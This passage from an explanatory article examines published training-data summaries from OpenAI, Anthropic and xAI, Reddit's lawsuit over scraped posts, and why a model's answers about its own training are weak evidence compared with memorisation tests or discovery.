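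ClaudeBot started collecting in March 2024, and even by Anthropic's account, the company didn't put Reddit on the block list until about two months later. ClaudeBot therefore had time to collect Reddit pages, but the summary doesn't show whether it did. OpenAI's period starts before the company existed, so it must cover more than the company's own crawling.

The size brackets are too broad to show whether a corpus includes Reddit. A Reddit archive as large as Dolma's would be less than 1 per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus, and a developer could add or remove it without changing any answer on the form. All three companies also obtained private data sets from third parties that they don't name, and any of these might contain Reddit text.

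OpenAI has a publicly known licence with Reddit, but its summary doesn't show whether Reddit posts went into GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI answered the question about commercial licences by ticking "Other" instead of yes or no. It explained that its partnerships may include the right to show content in its products and access to non-public material, and that it doesn't make such deals only to obtain public data.

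The companies' promises about robots.txt differ too. OpenAI says its crawler is designed to respect the file, and reports taking steps to apply robots.txt signals to public web data sets where it has those signals for the sites in them. Anthropic promises that ClaudeBot will follow the file "where appropriate", but doesn't explain when it would not be appropriate. That promise covers only Anthropic's own crawler, so it wouldn't remove Reddit posts from an old archive. xAI says it respects opt-out signals but doesn't mention robots.txt.

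The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, looked for all the summaries that developers had published by early August. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab found 39, assessed 38 of them, and believed that 20 more models should have had one. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab used Reddit's suit as an example, because Anthropic's summary listed no crawled domains to compare with Reddit's allegations.

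Most of the summaries got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The group chose its own grading method and interpretation of the law, and a regulator might be more lenient. But the website names are missing however the summaries are graded, and OpenAI left them out again in the GPT-6 Astra summary it published a month later.

AIAL also found that most providers who use Common Crawl don't specify which snapshots. This is a serious omission for anyone trying to trace Reddit text, because they could otherwise count the reddit.com pages in each snapshot and get an upper limit on how many Common Crawl supplied, before the developer's filters. Without the snapshots, an outsider can show that Reddit pages might have been available, but not that a developer used them.

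### Asking a model about its training

The judge in the Anthropic case counted an answer from Claude in Reddit's favour, according to the National Law Review. Claude had answered that it didn't know whether Anthropic had deleted the Reddit user data scraped for training, and this helped Reddit show that it had adequately alleged interference with its contracts. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would be enough if they were true, so the ruling doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable evidence of what its developer did with the data.

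Training adjusts a model's parameters but leaves the model no list of the documents it was trained on. When someone asks whether it was trained on Reddit, the model generates a likely answer based on what it has learned about language models in general, its developer's guidance in post-training, and the wording of the question. News articles about Reddit's lawsuit could make "yes" the likely answer, whether or not the model was trained on Reddit.

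The value of such an answer depends on how much more likely the model would be to give it if the claim were true:

odds after the answer = odds before × P(answer | claim true) / P(answer | claim false).

Suppose a model asked whether it was trained on Reddit posts would answer "yes" 90 per cent of the time if it was and 60 per cent of the time if it was not (these figures are invented). A "yes" would multiply the odds that it was by 1.5, so someone who started at 50 per cent should move only to 60 per cent. If the question is whether the developer deleted some data, the answer "I don't know" is probably equally likely either way, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

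A better test is to give the model the opening of a distinctive Reddit comment and see whether it can reproduce the rest word for word. The tester has to turn off web search so the model can't look the comment up. Other sites also shouldn't have copied the comment. Running the same test on similar comments written after the model's training would show how often it succeeds by guessing.

A long exact match would be good evidence that the comment was in the training text. It wouldn't show whether the developer scraped the comment from Reddit, found it in Common Crawl or bought it from a data company. Finding no match would show very little, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training text.

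Anyone with the developer's records could answer most of these questions. If Reddit's case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, Reddit can ask for Anthropic's crawler logs and lists of training data. Discovery in the authors' lawsuit revealed Anthropic's book scanning. But the company withdrew the spreadsheet of its training mixtures, so even a lawsuit may not make public how much of the data came from Reddit.
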